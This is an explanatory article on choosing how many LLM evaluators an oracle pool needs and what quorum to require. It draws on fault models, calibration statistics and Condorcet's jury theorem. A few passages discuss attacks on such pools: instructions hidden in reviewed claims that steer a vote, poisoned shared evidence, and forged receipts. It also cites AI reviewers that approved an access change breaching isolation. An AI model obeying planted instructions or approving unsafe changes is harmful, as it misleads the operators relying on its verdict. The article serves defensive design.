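# How many independent evaluators an AI oracle pool needs: choosing pool size and quorum from a fault model

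## What an AI oracle pool is and what its size must guarantee

An AI oracle pool is a group of automated evaluators, usually large language models, that vote on a question a computer system has to settle but cannot check itself. The system counts the votes and acts on the result. For example, an insurer's software may have to act on whether a flight left late, a betting exchange's on whether two countries signed a treaty, and an online shop's on whether a parcel arrived. These facts lie outside the software, so a person or a model has to judge them from tracking logs, photographs, news reports and people's accounts. A single model can do this but will sometimes be wrong. Several models voting may be wrong less often, but each additional model adds cost and delay, and they may all make the same mistake.

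How many evaluators a pool needs, and how many must agree, depends on how they fail. A designer who expects occasional, unrelated errors would choose different numbers from one who expects an attacker to control two members. The pool's fault model is the written list of these assumptions.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "oracle" in this sense comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly by repeating the same calculations. Programs that run on a blockchain, called smart contracts, can use only data already on the ledger. An intermediary, the oracle, has to supply anything else. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, quotes the developer Mike Hearn making this point about Bitcoin as early as 2011. The oracle problem is that the intermediary brings back the need for trust that the blockchain was meant to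 remove. A blockchain can guarantee that nobody has altered a record since its entry, but not that the record was true.

Some early oracles attached a cryptographic proof that the data had come unaltered from a named source, but this doesn't help if the source is wrong. Orisi, an early Bitcoin project, used several reporters so that no single one could falsify an answer, but the reporters could collude, and one person could pose as many of them. Using several reporters is now common. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a committee of servers that fetch the data separately and a mechanism that combines their answers. The design assumes that fewer than some fraction of the servers, such as a third, are malicious.

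Most of these systems relay structured data such as prices. Language models could extend them to evidence that needs interpretation. Allen and colleagues give the example of an insurance contract that takes in claim narratives, police reports and repair shops' inspection reports. Caldarelli objects that a model still depends on inputs the blockchain cannot verify. This objection applies equally to a pool, because adding members does not help if a forged delivery photograph can fool all of them.

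The use of voting to compensate for unreliable components predates blockchains. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote that they knew only one way to build a reliable computer without intrinsically reliable components, which was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. They stated that this assumes all working processors produce the same output. Ordinary processors do when given the same input, but two language models that are working properly can read the same file and disagree, or agree and both be wrong.

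*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) builds its analysis on this difference. In its example, a group of AI reviewers checks a request to widen an account's access rights. Every reviewer authenticates correctly, answers on time and follows the voting rules, but together they approve a change that breaches the system's isolation boundary. The traditional count of faulty members would be zero, because none broke the protocol. The size formulas of distributed computing therefore do not carry over to model evaluators unchanged.

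The practice of polling several language models comes from grading other models' answers. Researchers had mostly used one large model as the grader, typically GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of three smaller models from different developers, each scoring separately, with a vote to pool the scores. On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost, although on one of the three a single small model did slightly better than the panel. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) calls the method "LLM-as-a-Jury" and defines it as three or more model judges deciding yes-or-no questions by majority. An error in an oracle pool wrongly pays out or withholds money, rather than shifting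 a benchmark score as it would in a grading panel.

### The path of a claim through a pool

For example, an online shop's software might pay a refund claim only if a pool approves it. When a customer reports that a parcel never came, the software first turns the claim into a yes-or-no question, states what would count as a yes, and gathers the courier's log, the driver's photograph, and the customer's messages as evidence.

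*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested one such pool, made up of three models from different developers, on 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. For each question, the system ran a search, collected up to ten sources, and discarded anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. All three models received the same packet of sources, which made the comparison between them fair but also meant that anything missing from the packet was missing for all of them.

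Each evaluator, or voting member of the pool, then reaches its own verdict. Other authors call the members judges, jurors, validators or nodes. In Kota's system, each model returned a yes or a no, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its reasons, without seeing the other models' answers. In Supra's *Threshold AI Oracles* (2025), a proposed design for blockchain oracles, the members argue first. One of them summarises the discussion, and the members vote to accept, reject or contest the summary. Kota tested a version of this approach and found that when the models read one another's reasoning before a second vote, accuracy fell from about 83% to about 76%, below that of any of the three models working alone. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong answers drawing other models away from correct ones.

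The system then counts the votes. The quorum threshold, written q, is the number of approving votes a claim needs. Kota's pool required two out of three, and when one model failed to answer and the other two split, the result defaulted to no. With this default, a missing vote counts against the claim. Supra would vary the threshold with the stakes, requiring a supermajority of a large quorum when much money is at risk and accepting a smaller quorum for routine updates.

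If at least q members approve, the shop pays. If fewer do, the shop can reject the claim or escalate it to a larger group, a stronger evaluator or a human. In Supra's design, a vote that misses the threshold leads to another round with a different summariser, and a persistent deadlock goes to a larger oversight committee or, optionally, to human review. Kota proposes escalating much sooner, whenever the three models don't all agree with high confidence. The pool would then settle 47% of the questions itself, get 97.87% of those right, and leave the rest to people.

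The pool is the full set of available evaluators, and a committee is the subset that votes on one case. A system with twenty evaluators might use five for an ordinary claim and all twenty for an expensive one. When everyone votes, N is the size of the pool. The threshold always refers to the group that votes, so requiring three approvals is strict for a committee of three but lax for a pool of twenty.

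### Two guarantees that pull against each other

A pool can fail the shop by approving a bad claim (a false approval) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection). Both terms apply to a single evaluator's vote as well as to the pool's final decision, and the error rates for votes and final decisions can differ enormously. Together, the pool's size and threshold must ensure that bad claims seldom pass and good claims seldom get stuck. In distributed computing, these properties are called safety and liveness.

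He and Yu give each property its own allowance for error, partly because the two fail for different reasons. A bad claim passes only when enough members endorse it, but a good claim can fail because members misjudge it, abstain, run out of time or return something the system cannot read.

In the refund example, each evaluator wrongly approves 10% of bad claims and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The shop will tolerate a pool that wrongly approves at most 1 in 1,000 bad claims and wrongly rejects at most 1 in 1,000 good ones. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 claims in a year, of which 5,000 are bad. One evaluator alone would approve about 500 bad claims and reject about 9,500 good ones, while the shop's limits allow 5 and 95.

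The 10% error rate is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, but it is plausible. Allen and colleagues report a Chainlink Labs test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, settled 1,660 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It got 89.3% right overall and 99.7% right on sports. The error rate depends on both the model and the type of question, so the shop would have to measure its own.

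Now suppose three evaluators vote and, for now, that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake on a claim doesn't make another's more likely. If the shop requires all three to approve, a bad claim passes only when all three err, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A good claim passes only when all three are correct, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the pool rejects 27.1% of good claims. With a threshold of two, a bad claim passes if exactly two members err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.001), for a total probability of 0.028.

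| Approvals required | Bad claims approved | Good claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Raising the threshold lets fewer bad claims through (middle column) but refuses more honest customers (right-hand column). Unanimity just meets the shop's limit on bad claims, but it refuses more than 25,000 honest customers a year. Majority voting makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator, but still exceeds both limits by a factor of 28. Since no threshold lets a pool of three meet both limits, the shop needs better evaluators or more of them. The jury theorem gives conditions under which adding evaluators makes a majority vote more accurate.

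The same trade-off appears with real models. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had committees of one to six open models review 492 database queries written by language models, and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Some single judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Adding a second or third judge helped only slightly. Committees of four or five passed few wrong queries, but they also passed fewer correct ones, since "every extra judge is another chance to veto". The choice of models made a visible difference at every size.

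The table's figures probably make a real pool look more reliable than it is, because they assume that evaluators err independently, and models often err on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The shop stated its limits as probabilities. Engineers of distributed systems more often guarantee that the system works correctly as long as no more than f members are faulty, whichever members they are and whatever they do. A member that may behave in any way, including the most harmful, is called compromised, or "Byzantine" in older terminology. Worst-case guarantees lead to short formulas for size. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, gives 3f + 1 processors, or 2f + 1 with digital signatures, as necessary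 or sufficient for tolerating f faults.

A worst-case guarantee can be given without knowing error rates, and it holds even against an attacker who chooses when to attack and coordinates the members under their control. However, *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee lapses entirely once f + 1 members fail, which always has some probability. The paper uses the example of Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data in step. Three machines running Raft tolerate one failure. If each machine has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the system works correctly 99.97% of the time, because two or more machines fail together in about 3 cases out of 10,000. Nine machines, each with an 8% chance of failing, give the same 99.97%.

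Counting only f can also hide the trade-off between safety and liveness. Frank and colleagues compare groups of four and five servers running PBFT, a protocol that allows for malicious members. Both groups tolerate one faulty server, so the fifth server doesn't increase f, but the larger group uses a quorum of four votes instead of three. They calculate that, at a 1% failure rate, safety failures are 42 to 60 times rarer in the larger group and liveness failures are about 1.67 times as common.

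A probabilistic guarantee is closer to what the shop wants to know, which is how much money it will lose and how many customers it will wrong. But it also requires someone to measure the evaluators' error rates and how often they err together, and the resulting figure is an average over the kinds of claim measured. A fraudster who finds one type of forged receipt that the evaluators accept will send it repeatedly, and the error rate on those claims will be far higher than one in 1,000.

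A pool of language models needs both statements. Suppose an attacker controls one of the shop's three evaluators, and the threshold is two. The shop is safe by the classical count, because one vote cannot reach the threshold. But that count is valid only if the other two members judge correctly, and each of them wrongly approves 10% of bad claims. A bad claim now passes if either one makes a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This is almost seven times the 2.8% for the same pool with no compromised members, and worse than the 10% for a single uncompromised evaluator.

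## Writing down the fault model

That 19% combines compromise with honest error. A fault model lists them separately because the shop can measure how often its evaluators make mistakes but has to assume how many of them an attacker might control. Each entry also records whether the fault makes the pool approve bad claims, reject good ones or both, and whether it affects evaluators one at a time or together.

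### Listing the faults

One way to build the list is to follow a claim through the system and ask what could go wrong at each step. The evidence may be incomplete or forged. An evaluator may fail to answer, misjudge the file, or be under somebody else's control.

An evaluator gives no usable answer when its provider is down, when it replies too late, when it refuses, or when the software cannot read its output. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports that the smallest model tested produced unreadable output on 33% of one benchmark's cases. If a claim needs a fixed number of approvals, a missing vote can only cause a false rejection. But Kota's system took the majority of the votes that came back. Under that rule, if two of three votes are missing, the remaining evaluator decides alone, so missing votes can also cause a false acceptance. Unreadable output usually affects one evaluator,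 while an outage stops every evaluator that depends on the same provider.

Missing answers may also cluster on the cases that matter most. *UDHRBench* (2026) used language models to judge whether other models' answers respected human rights. One judge's built-in safety filter refused mainly the cases that contained violations. Leaving such refusals out of a test would make the evaluator look better than it is.

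A random error is one that might not recur if the evaluator judged the same file again. It can go in either direction and normally affects one evaluator at a time. Repeating the question shows how common such errors are. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put 259 disputed Polymarket questions to five models, three times each, and compared the answers with the final rulings of UMA, the oracle service that settles Polymarket's disputes by a vote of its token holders. The model Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 249 questions, but its majority answer differed from UMA's ruling on 28. Its answers varied on only 10 questions, so at least 18 of the 28 disagreements repeated on every run, and asking again would not have removed them.

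Repeated errors may come from a systematic bias, a lasting tendency in the evaluator. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured one such bias by asking models to choose between two answers and then reversing their order. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. A refund evaluator might likewise give too much weight to whichever account it reads first, the customer's or the courier's.

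A bias usually produces more of one mistake than the other, but the direction depends on the model. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that mark other models' solutions, 60 to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. In *UDHRBench*, one judge raised more false alarms than it missed violations, while the model Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its prompt contained no worked examples, and about five when it did. The prompt is therefore part of the evaluator, and changing it can change the error rates. A bias affects every copy of the model that has it, so five copies of one model will tend to err in the same direction.

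An evaluator can also read the file carefully, follow its instructions, and still endorse the wrong conclusion because the evidence is misleading. Kota gives two examples in which all three models were wrong. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in a season of *Saturday Night Live*. The search returned ten sources listing that season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three models answered no, although he did host. Another asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion. The correct answer was yes. The models found figures implying cuts of about $825 billion, but answered no because no source explicitly stated that the bill had become law.

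Both would be false rejections in a refund pool, while a forged receipt would cause a false approval. These faults tend to affect several evaluators at once because the evaluators all read the same file.

Finally, a compromised evaluator can cause either mistake. An attacker who has stolen the key to its account can make it approve a bad claim, reject a good one, or stay silent. An attacker who controls several evaluators can use them all on the same claim.

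### Evaluators that follow the rules and are wrong

An epistemic fault, in He and Yu's terms, is a wrong judgement by an evaluator that follows the voting protocol. Each of the AI reviewers that approved the unsafe change to access rights committed one. Rejecting a valid request or abstaining when a vote is needed also counts. The term includes random errors, biases and honest mistakes about evidence, but not compromise of the evaluator.

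Traditional fault counts miss such errors, so He and Yu considered counting every mistaken evaluator as compromised, which would let designers keep the old formulas. They concluded that this is safe but deliberately pessimistic. An honest evaluator that misreads a receipt doesn't also send contradictory votes to different parts of the system, so protecting against that behaviour requires a larger pool than necessary.

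They also distinguish errors that support the same wrong result from errors that don't. A coherent fault occurs when several evaluators reach the same wrong judgement, such as approving the same forged receipt, which can cost the shop money. A dispersive fault occurs when evaluators reject, abstain, time out or give incompatible answers, without gathering enough support for any one wrong result. This can leave an honest customer's claim short of the threshold. An individual evaluator's error rate doesn't show which kind of fault to expect, because evaluators that are each wrong 10% of the time could err on different claims or all on the same ones.

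### Measuring the two error rates

The numbers come from a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers. The designer runs each evaluator on it and calculates two rates:

- False-approval rate = bad claims approved ÷ bad claims tested
- False-rejection rate = good claims not approved ÷ good claims tested

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's reliability in essentially this way, from a small set of examples with human-checked labels. The second formula uses "not approved" so that a missing answer counts as a failure, because a missing answer doesn't help a claim reach the fixed number of approvals it needs.

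A single accuracy figure can be high even when an evaluator approves most bad claims. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. Suppose the shop used an evaluator with rates of exactly 96% and 25%. Since 95,000 of the shop's 100,000 yearly claims are good, the evaluator would be right on about 92% of claims, compared with 95% for one that approved everything. It would also approve 3,750 of the 5,000 bad claims.

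A high agreement rate can also hide the opposite tendency, rejecting correct answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model that graded answers to legal questions agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It rejected correct answers in 10.8% of all cases and approved wrong ones in 0.9%. A fault model instead needs the share of correct answers that were rejected and the share of wrong answers that were approved. Humans judged 72% of the answers correct, so the false-rejection rate was 10.8 ÷ 72, or 15%. They judged the other 28% incorrect, so the false-approval rate was 0.9 ÷ 28, or about 3%.

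Because the rates have different denominators, the set needs enough cases of both kinds. A random sample of 600 refund claims would contain only about 30 bad ones. The shop would do better to collect 300 good claims and 300 bad ones. This doesn't distort either rate, but it makes the overall accuracy meaningless.

Finding 300 bad claims is hard because the known ones are those that somebody caught. Frauds that fooled the shop's staff are missing from the set or, worse, included and labeled "good". If these frauds also tend to fool the evaluators, the measured false-approval rate will be too low.

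Reliable labels take time. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert forecaster checked 100 answers and spent an average of 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance. At that speed, labeling 600 refund claims would take 130 hours.

Some questions have disputed labels. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket question, with over $200 million in trading volume, on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelenskyy wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA's voters ruled that this did not count. A model that answered yes would score as wrong, though many traders agreed with it. The researchers He and Yu recommend recording each label's source and uncertainty separately from the evaluators' own errors.

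### Using the upper limit instead of the average

An evaluator that makes no errors on 300 bad claims probably still has a false-approval rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 cases, that is 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

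When there are errors, the upper limit is also the true error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson method, one of two that He and Yu use, and statistical software computes the limit directly.

Kota's results show how much the number of cases matters. The pool got 2 of 30 financial questions and 19 of 269 sports questions wrong. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 93.3% and 92.9%, but because there were far fewer financial questions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 20% for finance and 10% for sports. Many of Kota's questions were also variants of one another, with the full set of 1,189 coming from only 703 separate markets, so even these limits are somewhat optimistic. Similarly, the shop learns much less from 50 refund claims from one fraud ring than from 50 unrelated ones.

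A designer should use the upper limit in the size calculation because voting magnifies any error in the rate. The table shows an evaluator with an observed false-approval rate of 10% in tests of three lengths. The last column gives the risk for a pool of three that requires unanimity, if all three members are at the upper limit and err independently.

| Wrong approvals in the test | Upper limit | Bad claims the pool may approve |
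|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 24% | 14 in 1,000 |
| 30 of 300 | 13.3% | 2.4 in 1,000 |
| 300 of 3,000 | 11% | 1.3 in 1,000 |

With the average of 10%, the calculation would give 1 in 1,000 in every row, and the shop would believe it had met its limit. But the true rate could easily be higher than the average, in which case the pool would break its guarantee. A pool that is larger than necessary only wastes some model calls.

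It is reasonable to assume that all three evaluators are at their upper limits at once, because evaluators usually take the same test, and a set that happens to be easy will make all of them look more accurate than they are. And if the shop tries ten models and keeps the three with the fewest errors, some of those three were probably lucky, so it should measure them again on fresh cases.

The 95% also applies to each limit separately. Three evaluators with two rates each have six limits, and the chance that at least one of them is too low can be as high as 30%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the shop can allow each limit a sixth of that chance. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 4.8, and a clean test of 300 cases supports a limit of 1.6% instead of 1%.

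Testing the whole pool directly would avoid the multiplication, but it needs far more cases. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, the pool would have to judge about 3,000 bad claims without approving one, and the shop receives only 5,000 a year. He and Yu similarly point out that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of one failure in a million. Designers therefore usually test the members individually and calculate the pool's rate, so the result depends on what they assume about shared errors.

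### Rates for different kinds of question

An evaluator's error rate also depends on what it has to judge. The plausible 10% in the refund example came from a Chainlink test. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes the test, which used an oracle built on a single model, GPT-4o. The oracle rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected web pages, and reasoned to an answer. Its accuracy was 89.3% overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The error rate on politics was about 50 times the rate on sports, so the overall figure depends mostly on the mix of questions in the sample.

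Vass and colleagues attribute many of the errors to questions about timing. The system did well when an event, such as an American football game, had a clear end and an official result. It did poorly when it had to count how often Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin in a month, or tell which of two announcements came first. Refund claims raise similar questions, such as whether a customer complained before or after the return window closed.

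The sample probably favoured the model. It included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, and Kota points out that these are the ones with plenty of published information. Kota adds that nobody removed events GPT-4o might have seen in training.

Newer measurements vary just as widely. Kota's three-model pool, tested on markets that closed after April 2025, was right on 79.4% of political questions, 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions and 58.0% of company questions. Bosse and colleagues' system used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. The expert checked 100 of its answers and found four errors, from which Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Two of the errors were answers to questions that the system should have declared void. The Gemini agents on their own would have voided none of the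 1,499 questions in the full set, which shows a systematic bias towards giving an answer.

On the disputed questions that Wen and colleagues collected, the best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time. GPT-4o matched it 78.4% of the time, about eleven points below its score in the Chainlink test. The set-ups differed, but one would expect a drop on questions that people had already disputed. For comparison, Allen and colleagues report that the answers humans submit to UMA are 98.2% accurate.

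A system's measured accuracy can vary widely depending on whether its designers count the cases it should have left alone. UMA's experimental bot was about 95% accurate when early or ambiguous cases were excluded and about 78% accurate on all cases, according to *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (UMA, 2025). The higher figure is relevant only if the system can recognise such cases and hold them back.

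For the shop, this means measuring evaluators' error rates separately for each type of claim. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves 4% of bad claims about missing parcels and 22% of bad claims about damaged goods, and two thirds of bad claims are about missing parcels. It then approves 10% of bad claims overall. If approval requires the votes of all three such evaluators, and they err independently within each type, the pool would approve about 11 in 1,000 bad damage claims and 3.6 in 1,000 bad claims overall. Calculating from the 10% average would give only 1 in 1,000. The shop could choose a pool large enough for damage claims, or send those claims to a different pool.

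*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives similar advice for model grading. It recommends reporting both of a judge's rates with confidence intervals and treats using one calibration for several models' answers as needing justification.

### What a calibration set cannot supply

Testing evaluators on past claims can't reveal how many of them an attacker controls, because a compromised evaluator can answer every calibration case correctly and wait for a claim where a false answer is profitable. He and Yu's model excludes compromised evaluators from the error statistics, and the designer instead assumes a maximum number of them, f.

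That assumption is based on who has access to what. The shop can list the accounts, staff and suppliers through which somebody could control a verdict, and count the evaluators each would expose. If three evaluators run under one account, one stolen key compromises all three, and assuming f = 1 would be wrong. With separate accounts and administrators, f = 1 means the shop expects to withstand one breach but not two at the same time.

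Calibration also fails when an opponent chooses the cases. Suppose 3 of the 300 bad claims in the calibration set contain a certain kind of forged receipt, and every evaluator accepts it. Those three claims add only one percentage point to each evaluator's false-approval rate. If a fraudster then submits only claims with that kind of receipt, the rate is 100%. Work by He and Yu therefore distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average over a workload from one that holds for every case the system admits. Only the second kind still holds when an opponent picks the cases, and a random sample cannot establish it.

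Deliberately attacking the pool can reveal some of its weaknesses. He and Yu propose tests with poisoned evidence that all evaluators share, ambiguous policies, instructions hidden in the material under review, and traps aimed at one family of models. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the next attacker may try something the testers did not. If hidden instructions in a claim can dictate an evaluator's vote, He and Yu allow the designer to count that evaluator towards f, even if nobody has broken into it.

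### The fault table for the refund pool

Suppose the shop tests each candidate evaluator on 300 bad and 300 good claims. Each wrongly approves 21 of the bad claims and fails to approve 21 of the good ones, rejecting 15 and returning nothing readable for 6. Both observed rates are 7%, with upper limits just under 10%, so the shop writes down 10% for each. These figures hold only for the tested models, prompts and mix of claims. The shop keeps each evaluator under a separate account and assumes an attacker could take over one.

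| Fault | Example | Mistake it causes | Whom it strikes | Entry in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | A reply arrives too late | False rejection | One evaluator, or all from one provider | Part of the 10% false-rejection rate |
| Random error | A second run would give a different verdict | Both | One evaluator | Part of both 10% rates |
| Systematic bias | An evaluator trusts long, detailed complaints | Mainly one, depending on the model | Every copy of the model | Part of both 10% rates, checked for each claim type |
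| Honest mistake about evidence | The courier's log omits a failed delivery | Both | Most or all evaluators | Part of both 10% rates; the overlap between evaluators needs its own measurement |
| Compromise | Somebody steals an account key | Both | Every evaluator the attacker controls | At most f = 1, by assumption |
| Claim designed to deceive | A fraudster reuses a forgery that worked | False approval | Most or all evaluators | No reliable rate; attack tests and a limit on repeated claims |

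## Pool size when evaluators err independently

A pool is easiest to size when no evaluators are compromised and they err independently. In the refund example, each evaluator misjudges 10% of claims. The calculation goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about majority votes.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between one right answer and one wrong one by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to choose the right answer (counting only odd sizes, which rule out ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

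Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Add two voters to a group of n. They can change the result only if the existing votes are one apart. If the wrong side leads by one, both newcomers must be right to reverse the result, which has probability p². If the right side leads by one, both must be wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Writing n as 2m + 1, the net gain in accuracy is

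C(n, m) × pᵐ⁺¹ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. The last factor is positive only when p is above one half, so adding voters makes a group of poor voters worse.

The shop has two error rates, so it has to apply the theorem separately to bad claims and good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the equivalent condition for a court, which is that each judge must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. In the refund example, p is 90% for both kinds of claim, so one calculation covers both.

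### Calculating the size

Let e be the error rate, 1 − p. The probability that a particular set of k evaluators errs while the other N − k do not is eᵏ(1 − e)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(N, k) such sets. A majority is wrong when at least (N + 1)/2 evaluators err, so

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(N, k) eᵏ(1 − e)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N.

With five evaluators at 10% error, the chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Four err with probability 0.00045 and all five with probability 0.00001, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.00856, or 0.86%. Shteingart and colleagues' formula gives the same result starting from the 2.8% error for three evaluators. Adding two evaluators reduces the error by 3 × 0.9² × 0.1² × 0.8 = 0.0194, and 0.028 − 0.0194 leaves 0.0086.

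| Evaluators | Majority wrong at 10% error | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 21 | under 0.001% | 0.097% | 2.6% |
| 55 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.093% |

The shop's limit is 1 in 1,000, so it needs nine evaluators and a threshold of five approvals. In a year, this pool would approve four or five of the shop's 5,000 bad claims and reject about 85 of its 95,000 good ones.

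If each evaluator errs 20% of the time, the shop would need 21 evaluators, twelve more than at 10%. It would need 55 at 30% and about 235 at 40%. In a large pool, each additional pair of evaluators multiplies the pool's error rate by roughly 4e(1 − e), where e is the error rate of each evaluator. This factor is 0.36 when e is 10% but 0.84 when e is 30%, so at 30% each pair removes only about a sixth of the pool's remaining error.

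The 10% error rate is the upper limit from the shop's tests. At the observed rate of 7%, a pool of seven would be enough, but if the true rate were 10%, that pool would be wrong in 2.7 cases per 1,000.

Averaging error rates over different kinds of claim causes a larger mistake. Nine evaluators like the earlier one, with false-approval rates of 4% for missing parcels and 22% for damaged goods, would approve about 29 in 1,000 bad damage claims and about 10 in 1,000 bad claims overall. The overall figure is eleven times the one calculated from their 10% average. Damage claims would need a pool of 25. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn against this kind of averaging in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. In one of their examples, advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, an average of 70%. A majority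 vote of 13 advisers would be right 94% of the time if each adviser were 70% accurate on every question, but only 76% of the time on the actual mixture.

Some designers already use the binomial formula to choose pool size. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) aim for a manufacturing standard of 3.4 errors per million. They calculate that this takes 13 votes at a 5% error rate and 21 at 10%, matching the formula. For error rates of 1% and 2%, they give 9 and 11 votes, each two more than the formula requires.

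The nine evaluators will often disagree even when nothing is wrong. If each errs on 10% of claims, all nine are right on only 39% of claims, and they disagree on the other 61%. A pool that is unanimous much more often than that may have been tested on easy claims, or its members may make the same errors. A close vote is weaker evidence than the pool's overall accuracy suggests. If good and bad claims are equally likely, a 5–4 verdict is right 90% of the time, the same as a single evaluator, because four of the majority's votes cancel the four dissents.

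### Odd and even sizes

Adding a tenth evaluator to the nine doesn't help. The tenth vote matters only when the first nine split 5–4 and it joins the smaller side to make a tie. If a coin flip then decides, the extra vote is as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. Sasahara and colleagues likewise calculate that 13 and 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, both reach 93.8% accuracy.

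If the shop requires more than half of the votes for approval, a 5–5 tie means rejection rather than a coin flip. Ten evaluators with a threshold of six would approve only 0.015% of bad claims but reject 0.16% of good ones, so the larger pool would exceed an error limit that the smaller one met. With equal error rates and equal limits on both mistakes, an odd pool and a simple majority are the natural choice. Other thresholds make sense when the rates or limits differ.

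### A bound that works by hand

A designer without a computer can use a formula that overstates the error but is easy to solve for N. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to fall from its average. For evaluators with equal accuracy and equal votes, it gives

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2N(½ − e)²).

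Setting the right-hand side to 1/1,000 gives N = ln(1,000) ÷ (2(½ − e)²), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% error, N is 6.91 ÷ 0.32 = 21.6. This rounds up to 23, the next odd number, whereas the exact answer was nine.

The Chernoff bound is closer and almost as simple. There are 2ᴺ ways for N evaluators to be right or wrong. In each one where the majority is wrong, at least half of them err, so its probability is at most (e(1 − e))ᴺᐟ². Multiplying the two gives

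P(majority wrong) ≤ (2√(e(1 − e)))ᴺ.

At 10% error this is 0.6ᴺ, which falls below 1 in 1,000 at N = 14, or 15 as an odd number.

| Error rate | Exact size | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| 20% | 21 | 31 | 39 |
| 30% | 55 | 81 | 87 |

A pool that satisfies either bound meets the target, but at 10% error the shop would buy fourteen unnecessary evaluators if it used Hoeffding's bound. The spreadsheet formula 1 − BINOM.DIST(4, 9, 0.1, TRUE) gives the exact probability that a majority of nine evaluators err, so there is little reason to size a pool from a bound. The bounds are more useful for seeing how pool size depends on the error rate and the target. Under Hoeffding's bound, halving the distance between the error rate and 50% quadruples the pool, while making the target ten times stricter adds only about seven evaluators at 10% error.

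### Evaluators with different accuracies

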